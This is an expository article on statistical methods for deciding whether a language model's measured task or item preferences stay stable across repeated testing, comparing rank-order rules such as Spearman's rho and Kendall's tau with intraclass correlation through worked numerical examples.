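# Statistical decision rules for declaring a language model's preference stable

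## Measuring a model's preference and asking whether it is stable

A decision rule for preference stability is a fixed procedure that uses repeated measurements of a language model's choices to judge whether the preference behind them is stable. Researchers ask models to choose between tasks or outcomes, and when a model makes the same choice often enough, they describe this as a preference. But a model can give different answers to the same question, and a tendency measured one month may be absent the next.

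"Preference" here means only a regularity in choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same descriptive sense in *AI Revealed Preferences*, a study of 20 models, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

Researchers on model welfare, who ask whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, are among those who need to know whether a model's preferences are stable. They cannot respect a preference that has gone by the next conversation. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) offers its experiments as a proof of concept for measurement in that field, and Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, notes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes task preferences in its welfare assessments. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a more basic division among researchers on model values. Some treat models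 as coherent entities with stable properties, while others probe how far those properties survive a change in the test. Stability also matters for security, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model without stable preferences may accept a series of trades that together leave it worse off. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires evidence of reliability before anyone describes a model in psychological terms at all.

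### Why one answer is a single draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A random draw from those probabilities then settles which token comes next. The conversion has one adjustable setting, the temperature $T$:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

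Suppose a model has to answer with the single letter A or B, and at temperature 1 the probability of A is 0.55. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.60, and at 0.1 to 0.88. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, so every answer is A. For one-letter answers, temperature therefore changes how often the model picks the leading option, but not which option leads. No such simple relationship holds for a model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses, because temperature also affects every token of the reasoning.

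Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, repeating each question ten times at temperature 0. Three models never changed their answer to a question. For the least consistent model, 95.9 per cent of answers matched its majority answer to the same question. Across models, the variation was concentrated in comparisons between films of similar standing. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI service that does not accept a temperature setting.

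One answer is therefore a single draw from a distribution, and may be a poor guide to that distribution. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a model play a text adventure in which it must eventually declare its quest complete or unreachable. In ten runs of the same game, the model declared the quest unreachable seven times and complete twice, and ran out of moves once. A researcher who ran the game only once could have reported any of these three results.

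### From choices to scores

Researchers can measure a model's preference by offering it the same choice many times and counting how often it picks each option. For example, a researcher might offer a model the task of sorting forty words into alphabetical order, with skipping the task as the fixed alternative. Each call opens a fresh conversation. Half the calls list the task first, and half list the alternative first. The model takes the task in 55 of 100 calls, so its choice rate is 0.55. A week later, on a second occasion, the researcher repeats all 100 calls and the model takes the task 51 times. Every rule for stability has to address whether the preference changed between the two occasions.

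Swapping the order of the options can change a model's answer. Yazan put pairs of personal qualities to four models in both orders, and for two of them the answer flipped in nearly half of the pairs that had a clear answer. *Social Priors* (2026) also tests both orders, in a design close to the running case: the model has to carry out whichever task it picks, but it can also opt out, which is assigned a value of zero. The study takes the probabilities of the letters A and B directly from the model instead of counting answers. This saves calls where the provider discloses those probabilities.

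With many options, researchers usually compare them in pairs and compress the results into one preference score per option. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the researchers collected all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, and computed each choice rate as the number of times out of ten that the model picked a given scenario. The commonest way to turn such counts into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ wins against $j$ at

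$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Only the ratios of strengths matter, so the fixed alternative can have strength 1. A task with a choice rate of 0.55 against it then has strength 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and a task with a rate of 0.80 has strength 4. The statistical model predicts that the second task will beat the first in 4/(4 + 1.22), or 77 per cent, of direct comparisons, even though the two have never been compared directly. Studies often report the logarithm of the strength, sometimes on the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 600 points corresponds to a 97 per cent chance of winning. Wang and colleagues also add a term for position, so that a tendency to pick the first option does not distort the scores.

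The Thurstonian model instead gives each option a normally distributed value. Each comparison draws a value for both options, and the option with the higher draw wins. The model goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) applied it to language models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which all values have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and $x$ beats $y$ with probability $\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\big)$. Here $\mu$ is an option's average value and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

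Both models assume that one score per option is enough. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines whether a single model's repeated choices instead mix several orderings. If they do, a choice rate of 0.5 could reflect either indifference or two opposed orderings that each apply half the time.

### Strong is not the same as stable

A preference is strong when its choice rate is far from one half, and stable when the rate, or the order of several options, is the same when measured again. A model that picks an option in 55 per cent of calls every week has a weak but stable preference.

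A preference can also be strong without its level being stable. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), a study of simulated groups of language models, tracked how often a model gave to a partner when it had no information to go on. The rate rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under an unchanged model name. The direction of the preference was stable, since both rates are above one half, and several of the study's comparisons between conditions also kept their direction. A claim of stability should therefore specify whether the level, the direction or the order has to return. It should also define what counts as a repeat. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), for example, measures stability across runs of the same prompt separately from stability across prompts that differ in irrelevant details.

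Strength and stability are easy to confuse because some natural measures of stability respond to strength. Bronder counted a result as stable if the same outcome came up in at least eight of ten runs. If a model picks one of two options at a constant rate of 0.55, one option or the other reaches eight out of ten in only about 13 per cent of ten-run rounds, so the rule usually classes the preference as not stable even though it never changes. At a constant rate of 0.95, the rule classes the preference as stable about 99 per cent of the time. The rule suits Bronder's purpose, which was to find out whether a single run is a safe summary, but it measures how concentrated the outcomes are within one occasion and does not compare occasions.

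Asking twice and checking whether the answers match has the same weakness. If a model picks an option with constant probability $p$, two independent answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That is 0.905 for $p = 0.95$ but 0.505 for $p = 0.55$, barely above chance, even though neither preference has changed. People show a similar pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses and later judged some of the pairs again. They chose the same side 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. If we treat these as simple two-way choices, constant probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.71 would produce the same figures without anyone changing their mind. The percentages are rough because there were only 75 repeated comparisons, but they are not evidence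 that the slight preferences had shifted.

Wang and colleagues measure preference strength as the average distance of the fitted win probabilities from 0.5. They measure coherence separately, by how often three options form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Neither measure requires testing the model on a second occasion, so even strong, coherent preferences may not be stable over time.

### From measurements to a verdict

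Researchers have two standard tools for judging whether 55 and then 51 acceptances out of 100 amount to a change. One is a significance test, which starts from a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data may count against. In this case, the null hypothesis would normally be that the underlying choice rate was the same in both weeks. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.57, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large.

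Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05, so they accept a false alarm in about one in twenty tests where the null hypothesis is true. Running more tests produces more false alarms. Yazan tested 32 qualities at a time, estimated that noise alone would produce about two "significant" results, and corrected for it. Piccolo and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating a high p-value as proof that nothing has changed. With ten calls a week, a drop from seven acceptances one week to four the next would not be statistically significant, but few people would call that preference stable.

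A confidence interval is more informative. A 95 per cent interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true value. The interval for the first week's choice rate runs from about 0.45 to 0.65. The interval for the change between the weeks runs from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 10.

Neither tool gives a verdict by itself. A decision rule needs a statistic computed from the data, a cut-off, and a list of possible verdicts. The cut-off may be a threshold (the lowest value of a reliability measure that counts as stable) or a margin (the largest change that still counts as negligible). Jee and Shaw's check for identical answers uses the average share of ten answers that match the majority as its statistic, with a threshold of 0.95, and its two possible verdicts are pass and fail.

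Piccolo and colleagues give a fuller example, though for the quality of emotion classification rather than preference. They ran each system with four wordings of the same question, took the standard deviation of its quality score, which lies between 0 and 1, and averaged this over their test sets. They set a margin of 0.02 for that average. They count stability as supported if the upper end of the average's 90 per cent confidence interval is below the margin, inconclusive if the average is below the margin but the upper end is not, and rejected if the average exceeds the margin. The rule requires stronger evidence to accept stability than to reject it, since an average slightly above 0.02 means rejection however wide the interval.

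Any such rule can produce two kinds of error. A false stable verdict means that the preference has changed by more than the rule allows, and a welfare researcher who relies on it may go on honouring a preference that no longer exists. A researcher who relies on a false unstable verdict dismisses a real regularity. Lowering a threshold or widening a margin makes false stable verdicts more likely and false unstable verdicts less likely.

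The third verdict, "undetermined", is for data that show neither stability nor instability. Suppose the researcher in the running case had set a margin of ten points. The interval for the change includes zero, but it also includes drops of well over ten points, so the verdict is "undetermined" and the researcher needs more calls. A rule with only two verdicts has to assign such cases to one of them. Bronder's rule classes them as "not stable", and Bronder's study had already noted, before the runs, that ten runs can detect little beyond large differences.

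Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, analysis and decision rule before collecting the data, in a form that others can later check. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of information retrieval inside language models, recorded its deciding sample and numerical thresholds in a file before running that sample. Lin's checklist adds the unit of analysis and the stopping rule, which fixes when data collection ends. Other studies have been less strict. Bronder drafted the eight-out-of-ten rule while the games were running, though before reading any results. Piccolo and colleagues, who state that they did not preregister, set their margin after they knew every system's average score but before they tested any comparison, and they added the verdict rule for prompt wording later still.

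## The case for judging stability by rank order

Researchers who judge stability by rank order treat a preference as an ordering of options. If a model chooses a sorting task more often than a summarising task this month and does so again next month, they count its preference as stable, even if the gap between the two choice rates has changed. For a longer list, they rank the options on each occasion and check whether the ranking is the same.

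The main argument for judging stability by rank order is that preference scores have no natural unit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* explains that choice theory begins with two conditions on a chooser's preferences. They are complete if the chooser can compare any two options, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. When both conditions hold for a finite list of options, each option can be given a utility, a number that is higher for preferred options. But any other set of numbers in the same order would represent the preferences equally well, so the size of a reported change, such as 0.3, depends partly on the choice of scale.

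That choice can decide the verdict. The usual way to compare two occasions is a test-retest correlation, normally Pearson's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are option $i$'s scores on the first and second occasions, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. The correlation is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. Suppose a model accepts four tasks at rates of 0.99, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30 in the first week, and 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30 in the second. Pearson's correlation between the weeks is 0.98 for the choice rates, but 0.90 for the logarithms of the corresponding Bradley-Terry strengths. From the same data, a researcher with a threshold of 0.95 would call the preference stable if they used choice rates and unstable if they used log strengths. The tasks rank in the same order in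 both weeks on either scale.

Asking for answers in dollars does not guarantee that they fall on a coherent scale. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes. Some prompts asked how much the person would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room. Others asked how far the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between two offers. If both kinds of answer came from a single scale of value, the difference between the stated prices for two offers would match the stated price change. The researchers found large and persistent mismatches. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about what models themselves choose.

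Many decisions also depend only on the order. A welfare researcher who has to assign a model one of two tasks can do so by knowing which it prefers, without knowing how strongly. Supporters of intraclass correlation object that a test of rank order ignores levels, so it does not detect a fall of 20 points in every choice rate.

### Ways to compare two rankings

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. If there are $n$ options and no ties, it reduces to

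$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places by which option $i$ has moved. Because the distances are squared, one option that moves ten places lowers rho much more than ten options that move one place each.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of options instead. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both occasions and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

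With no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.67 means that five in six pairs keep their order.

Ties are common when each choice rate comes from only a few calls. Suppose a model accepts four tasks 9, 6, 6 and 2 times out of ten in the first week, and 9, 7, 5 and 2 times in the second. Five of the six pairs keep their order and none reverses, but the middle pair has no order in the first week. The formula above gives 5/6, or 0.83, as if the tie were partly a disagreement. A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator:

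$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs on the first and second occasions. In the example, tau-b is $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or 0.91.

Two cruder measures are easier to explain. Top-choice agreement measures whether the same option comes first on both occasions, and a study with many lists can report the share of lists for which it does. Exact match measures whether the entire ranking is the same. Rho and tau have the same value whether the top two or the bottom two options trade places, but only a swap at the top changes the first choice, so they are poor guides for a researcher who cares only about the model's favourite.

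### The same threshold on lists of different lengths

The smallest change in a ranking without ties is a swap of two neighbouring options. Its effect on rho and tau depends on the number of options. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square displacement, a kind of average of how many places each option has moved, when rho is exactly 0.80.

| Options | Rho after one swap | Tau after one swap | Exact match after one swap | Displacement when rho is 0.80 |
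|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | fails | 0.7 places |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | fails | 1.8 places |
| 200 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | fails | 37 places |

A threshold for rank agreement can't be interpreted without knowing the number of options. With four options and no ties, the highest possible value of Spearman's rho below 1 is 0.80, so a rule that rho must exceed 0.80 requires an exact match. With 200 options, the same rule allows the typical option to move by more than a sixth of the length of the list.

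Short lists also make it easier to pass by luck. Of the 24 possible orders of four options, one matches the first week's ranking exactly and three differ only by swapping two adjacent options. A model that answered at random would therefore reach a rho of at least 0.80 in one follow-up out of six. With ten options, it would do so less than once in 200.

### Two hundred films, ranked five times

Jee and Shaw's film study applies a rank rule at full scale. They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral on 200 films, of which 80 were critically acclaimed without great commercial success, 80 were commercially successful without such acclaim, and 40 were both. In each of five independent runs, a model made 4,000 pairwise choices at temperature 0, with the films in random order. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each run and computed Spearman's rho for every pair of runs.

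The researchers set their pass criteria before the analysis. Besides the 0.95 threshold for repeated questions, they required the mean rho to exceed 0.80 both between runs and between three wordings of the question. The 0.80 figure is in line with general benchmarks for reliable measurement. The wordings asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. Only the four larger models took the wording test.

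Every model passed every test it took. Mean rho ranged from 0.831 to 0.925 between runs, and from 0.843 to 0.884 between wordings. As a contrast, Jee and Shaw included a fourth wording that asked the model to recommend a film to a general audience. Its rankings had a mean rho of only about 0.26 to 0.31 with those from the other wordings. This low correlation makes the high figures more convincing because it shows that the procedure doesn't return much the same list for every question.

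Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest agreement between runs, yet it was one of three models that never changed an answer to a repeated question. Its rankings therefore probably differed because of the choice of pairs, which is a more likely cause than random variation in its answers. Two hundred films make 19,900 pairs, and a run of 4,000 comparisons can cover only about a fifth of them, so each run ranked the films from a different sample of pairs. If that explains the differences, covering more pairs would have helped, but repeating the same questions would have made little difference.

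A model can pass at 0.80 on a long list if it sorts the items into the same broad classes each time, even with no stable order inside them. For example, a model that always put the 200 films into the same three tiers, of 40, 80 and 80 films, but shuffled the films within each tier at random in every run would have an expected rho of 0.86 between runs. The real models did not behave like this, since their preferences between the three groups of films overlapped. Stable broad classes are enough to support Jee and Shaw's main conclusion, which concerns groups of films, but not a claim that a model prefers the 60th film to the 75th. Their final ranking averages the strengths from all five runs, so it should be steadier than any single run.

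### Could the choice of pairs inflate agreement?

Jee and Shaw chose pairs adaptively. They began each run with broad coverage, aiming for at least 15 comparisons per film. They then paired films whose current strengths were similar, and used the remaining calls on boundaries in the ranking, particularly within the top quarter. This takes fewer calls because comparing a strong film with a weak one usually has a predictable result and adds little information.

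Adaptive selection has a troubled history in educational assessment, where examiners use the same method, under the name comparative judgement, to rank pupils' work. The standard measure of quality there is scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the variance in the fitted strengths is real:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2}$$

$S^2$ is the variance of the estimated strengths, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. With an MSE of 1, a variance of 2 gives a reliability of 0.50 and a variance of 5 gives 0.80. Anything that spreads out the estimates without a matching rise in their standard errors therefore makes the assessment look more reliable. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can do this, and that the reliability coefficient can exceed 0.8 even when the data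 are random.

Suppose the judges decide each comparison by tossing a coin. Some essays win their early comparisons by luck, and the procedure then pairs them mostly with other lucky essays. Few later comparisons pair a lucky essay with an unlucky one, so there is little data to correct the gap in scores that arose by chance.

In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, with pairs either chosen at random or matched on their wins so far. They tried four corrections for bias in the Bradley-Terry estimates. All four greatly reduced the bias when the pairs were random, but only one did so when they were matched. They warn that the bias may change the order of the items as well as raise the reported reliability. They also report that one commercial platform made its pairing less adaptive because of such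 concerns, and that another stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

Jee and Shaw acknowledge a related risk in their own design, which is that films with good early results receive more comparisons, so the final ranking could depend on early luck. They reply that luck would differ from run to run, so rankings that depended on it would have a low rho between runs. This is a sound answer to the coin-tossing problem. A correlation between independent runs can show that a second set of comparisons put different items at the top, whereas scale separation reliability cannot, because it comes from a single set. If the models had answered at random, each run might have looked reliable by itself, but rho between runs would have averaged about zero. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list split-halves reliability as the other widely used estimate. It correlates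 the results from two halves of the data, and agreement between runs is closer to this than to scale separation.

The reply does not cover distortions that recur in every run. The third phase always favours the top quarter of the list, so the positions of those films are more precise than the rest, and a single rho for all 200 films hides the difference. A bias that pushed the same films in the same direction each time would also raise agreement. Adaptive selection could therefore have raised the figures slightly, though it could hardly have produced values of 0.83 to 0.93 on its own. Comparing these rankings with one from randomly chosen pairs would show how large the effect is.

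### Is there a single order to return to?

A ranking can be stable only if the model's choices can be ranked, and the clearest sign that they can't is a cycle among three options. Jee and Shaw found cycles in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of the sets of three films for which a model had compared all three pairs, depending on the model. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of sets, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry models produced them in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent. A single order therefore describes the models' choices among these films well at temperature 0.

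*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies a stricter test. The researchers gave seven open-weight models four lists of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four prompts and both orders of presentation. If each option has one fixed score and every choice adds the same kind of independent noise, the choice rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

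$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12$$

If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

Small violations will occur by chance, so the researchers estimated how large the average violation would be from chance alone. They ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve in which the chance of winning never falls as the gap in average win rate grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and compared the average violation in these with the average in the real data. The real violations were significantly larger for nearly all combinations of model and list. This held within each fixed combination of prompt and order of presentation, so mixing prompts was not the cause.

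The size of the excess varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the median excess was 0.0002 on the probability scale, which is too small to matter in practice. For OLMo 3 7B on the driving dilemmas, it was 0.092.

A violation can also leave the ranking intact. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time, the condition fails by 0.30, yet the majority choices still give the order A, B, C. Supporters of rank order need only the weaker condition that majority choices do not form cycles, though cycles do sometimes occur. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

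The researchers propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent orderings. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with up to five such orderings and measured how many carried substantial weight. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and list, a single ordering took almost all the weight. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the driving dilemmas, the number was almost five. On city populations, the same model put Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main ordering, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. Allowing for several orderings also improved predictions for unseen pairs in most cases. But the eight combinations with a single ordering failed the transitivity test too, so multiple orderings cannot fully explain the failures. The researchers accept that noise shared between comparisons could produce a similar pattern. Four of the 28 fits also had technical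 problems.

If they are right about even some models, a stable ranking is harder to interpret. Suppose a model follows one ordering in 60 per cent of calls and its exact reverse in the other 40 per cent. With enough calls, the overall ranking is the same every week and rho is close to 1, even though the model reverses that ranking in four calls out of ten. If the share of the first ordering then falls to 45 per cent, the overall ranking reverses and rho falls to −1, although the two orderings are unchanged and the model's use of each has shifted by only 15 points.

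### Why near-ties change places

The most common practical problem with rank rules is that sampling noise can reorder tasks with similar choice rates even when the preference has not changed. Suppose a model's true choice rates for four tasks are fixed at 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.53, and a researcher measures each with 100 calls on two occasions. The tasks at 0.80 and 0.55 will come out in the wrong order less than once in 10,000 occasions. For the tasks at 0.55 and 0.53, the expected gap is two acceptances, while the standard deviation of the gap is about seven. They come out in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time and tie about 5 per cent of the time, so the two occasions put them in opposite orders in about 42 per cent of studies. Each time this happens, exact match fails, rho drops to 0.80 and tau drops to 0.67.

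More calls reduce the chance of a wrong order only slowly. The researcher would need roughly 3,400 calls for each of the two tasks to bring that chance below 5 per cent on one occasion. If the true rates were equal, no number of calls would be enough. Ten options with identical choice rates would have an average rho of zero between occasions, even if the model never changed.

Ford and colleagues cite research in which people's intransitive judgments also cluster among options of nearly equal value. The inconsistent answers in the film study followed the same pattern, and at least one audit of model preferences failed its ranking criterion because of near-ties.

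A supporter of rank order can reasonably reply that the rule should not require an order where there is none. Before the first occasion, the researcher can declare that options within, say, ten points of each other count as tied, and then require only that the clearly separated pairs keep their order. In the four-task example, this leaves five pairs to check, and all five would nearly always keep their order. This rule is much better than a bare threshold for rho. But it depends on a margin that someone has to justify, and that margin is measured in points of choice rate, the kind of unit that judging by rank order was meant to avoid.

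## The case for judging stability by intraclass correlation

Suppose a model can accept or skip each of eight tasks, and it accepts them at rates of 0.90, 0.80 and so on down to 0.20. In a second test, every rate is half what it was. The tasks are in the same order, so Spearman's rho is 1.00. But the model accepted four of the tasks more than half the time in the first test, and it accepts none of the eight that often in the second. A researcher who kept assigning those four tasks because the ranking was stable would be going against the model's current choices.

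Supporters of the intraclass correlation (ICC) conclude that a stable preference has to keep its level as well as its place in the order. They also want a coefficient that shows how much of the observed spread in the scores is real. Critics argue that preference scores have no natural unit, but supporters can reply that a choice rate against a fixed alternative is a frequency. A fall from 0.80 to 0.40 means that the model takes the task in half as many calls, whatever utility scale a researcher prefers. If a supporter of rank order added skipping to the list as a ninth option, skipping would rise from the middle of the ranking to the top, but rho would fall only to about 0.80.

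### Splitting the variance

Let $x_{ij}$ be the score of item $i$ on occasion $j$. The simplest statistical model of the scores is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + v_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all items, $r_i$ is the distance of item $i$'s true score from that average, and $v_{ij}$ is the error on that occasion. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, the variances add up, and the total is $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2$. Two measurements of the same item share $r_i$ but have separate errors, so their covariance is $\sigma_r^2$. Dividing the covariance by the total variance gives the correlation between them:

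$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

The same fraction is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines reliability this way, with models in place of items.

Researchers have to estimate both variances from the data. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain the method for $n$ items and $k$ occasions. An item's average over $k$ occasions has variance $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2/k$. Multiplying the observed variance of these averages by $k$ gives the mean square between items, $B$, which therefore estimates $k\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2$. The mean square within items, $W$, is the average variance of an item's own scores, and it estimates $\sigma_v^2$. Solving for the two variances gives the one-way form of the ICC:

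$$\text{ICC}_{\text{one-way}} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W}$$

This form treats every difference between an item's scores as independent error. When all the rates fall together, that assumption is wrong, and a two-way model gives the common shift a term of its own:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_j$ is the shift that all items share on occasion $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The researcher has to decide whether the variance of the shift, $\sigma_c^2$, should count against stability. The consistency form leaves it out, while the absolute-agreement form includes it. Each form also has a version for a score averaged over $k$ measurements.

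| Form and usual names | Single measurement | Average of $k$ measurements | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way: ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | $\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2/k}$ | Do interchangeable repeats give the same score? |
| Two-way consistency: ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | $\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2/k}$ | Do the gaps between items return? |
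| Two-way agreement: ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | $\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2)/k}$ | Do the scores themselves return? |

The two-way forms need two more mean squares. The between-occasions mean square $O$ is $n$ times the variance of the occasion averages, and $E$ is the residual mean square after removing the item and occasion averages. The estimates are $(B-E)/k$ for $\sigma_r^2$, $(O-E)/n$ for $\sigma_c^2$ and $E$ for $\sigma_e^2$.

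The choice between a one-way and a two-way intraclass correlation depends on whether all items share the same conditions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatically written explanations for the internal features of language models, used the one-way form for random draws of example texts, because the draws were not a fixed set of conditions. It used a two-way form for a change of text corpus, which was a fixed condition. By the same reasoning, the one-way form suits individual calls on a task, which are interchangeable, and a two-way form suits two dated occasions, which are not.

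The numbered names in the table come from Shrout and Fleiss (1979). McGraw and Wong (1996) used C for consistency and A for agreement, so ICC(3,1) became ICC(C,1) and ICC(2,1) became ICC(A,1). The letters are less ambiguous, since researchers do not always use the numbers in the same way. *Intra-tester and inter-tester reliability of maximum isokinetic hip and knee strength measurements*, for example, describes its ICC(3,1) as a measure of absolute agreement.

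### The halved rates in full

In the example of the eight tasks, the average rate falls from 0.55 to 0.275. The mean squares are $B = 0.0675$, $O = 0.3025$ and $E = 0.0075$. With eight items and two occasions, the estimated variances are 0.0300 for real differences between tasks, 0.0369 for the common shift and 0.0075 for the remaining error. The two coefficients are

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{0.0300}{0.0300+0.0075} = 0.80$$

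$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{0.0300}{0.0300+0.0369+0.0075} = 0.40$$

Pearson's correlation for the same data is 1.00, the same as Spearman's rho.

The consistency ICC is below 1 because halving takes 45 points off the most popular task and only 10 off the least popular one. This shrinks the gaps between tasks, which adds to the error term in the formula. If every rate had instead fallen by 20 points, the gaps would be unchanged and the consistency ICC would be 1.00, while the agreement ICC would be 0.75. The consistency form therefore cannot detect the kind of change that supporters of the ICC say a rank rule misses, so their argument supports only the agreement form.

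The versions for averages give 0.89 for consistency and 0.57 for agreement. These higher figures describe the reliability of a task's average rate over both occasions. That average is of little use here because it mixes rates from before and after the change. To learn whether one occasion reproduces another, a researcher needs the single-measurement version.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-measurement forms instead of choosing one in advance. There is no sign of a common shift if the three are nearly equal. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there is a common shift, and they advise reporting both values. The one-way form, which is 0.21 in this example, is then invalid. They also suggest testing the shift for significance using the ratio $O/E$, which is about 40 here (p < 0.001).

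Eight tasks are very few for estimating an ICC. If the researcher treats them as a sample of all the tasks the model might face, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a consistency ICC of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. A rule that compares only the estimate with a threshold doesn't account for this uncertainty. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to meet the threshold.

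### Telling models apart, or recovering one model's profile

The same formulas apply whether the rows of data are items or models. With one row per item, all from the same model, the ICC shows whether that model's pattern of scores across items recurs when the test is repeated. With one row per model, it shows whether the test distinguishes between models. A high value for one does not imply a high value for the other. If 25 models all had the same perfectly stable profile, each would have an item-level ICC of 1, but there would be no differences between models. If a single model accepts a single task 55 times out of 100 and then 51 times out of 100, there is no variation across items or models, so the ICC is undefined.

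For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. A hundred of the items formed five scales, which measured how responsive, deferential, guarded, bold and verbose the models said they were. For each scale, Contreras correlated the 25 models' average scores from runs 1 to 15 with those from runs 16 to 30. The correlations ranged from 0.965 to 0.994.

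These are Pearson correlations, so they would not reveal a shift common to all models. They also cover a short period, because Contreras collected all the questionnaire answers between 19 and 26 March 2026. Contreras interprets them as evidence that repeated samples from the same 25 models agree, not as evidence about new models.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, with 157 items in all, five times in Chinese and five times in English. For each model and language, they calculated a consistency ICC with items as the rows. They report high values for most models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 had lower values but was still substantially repeatable.

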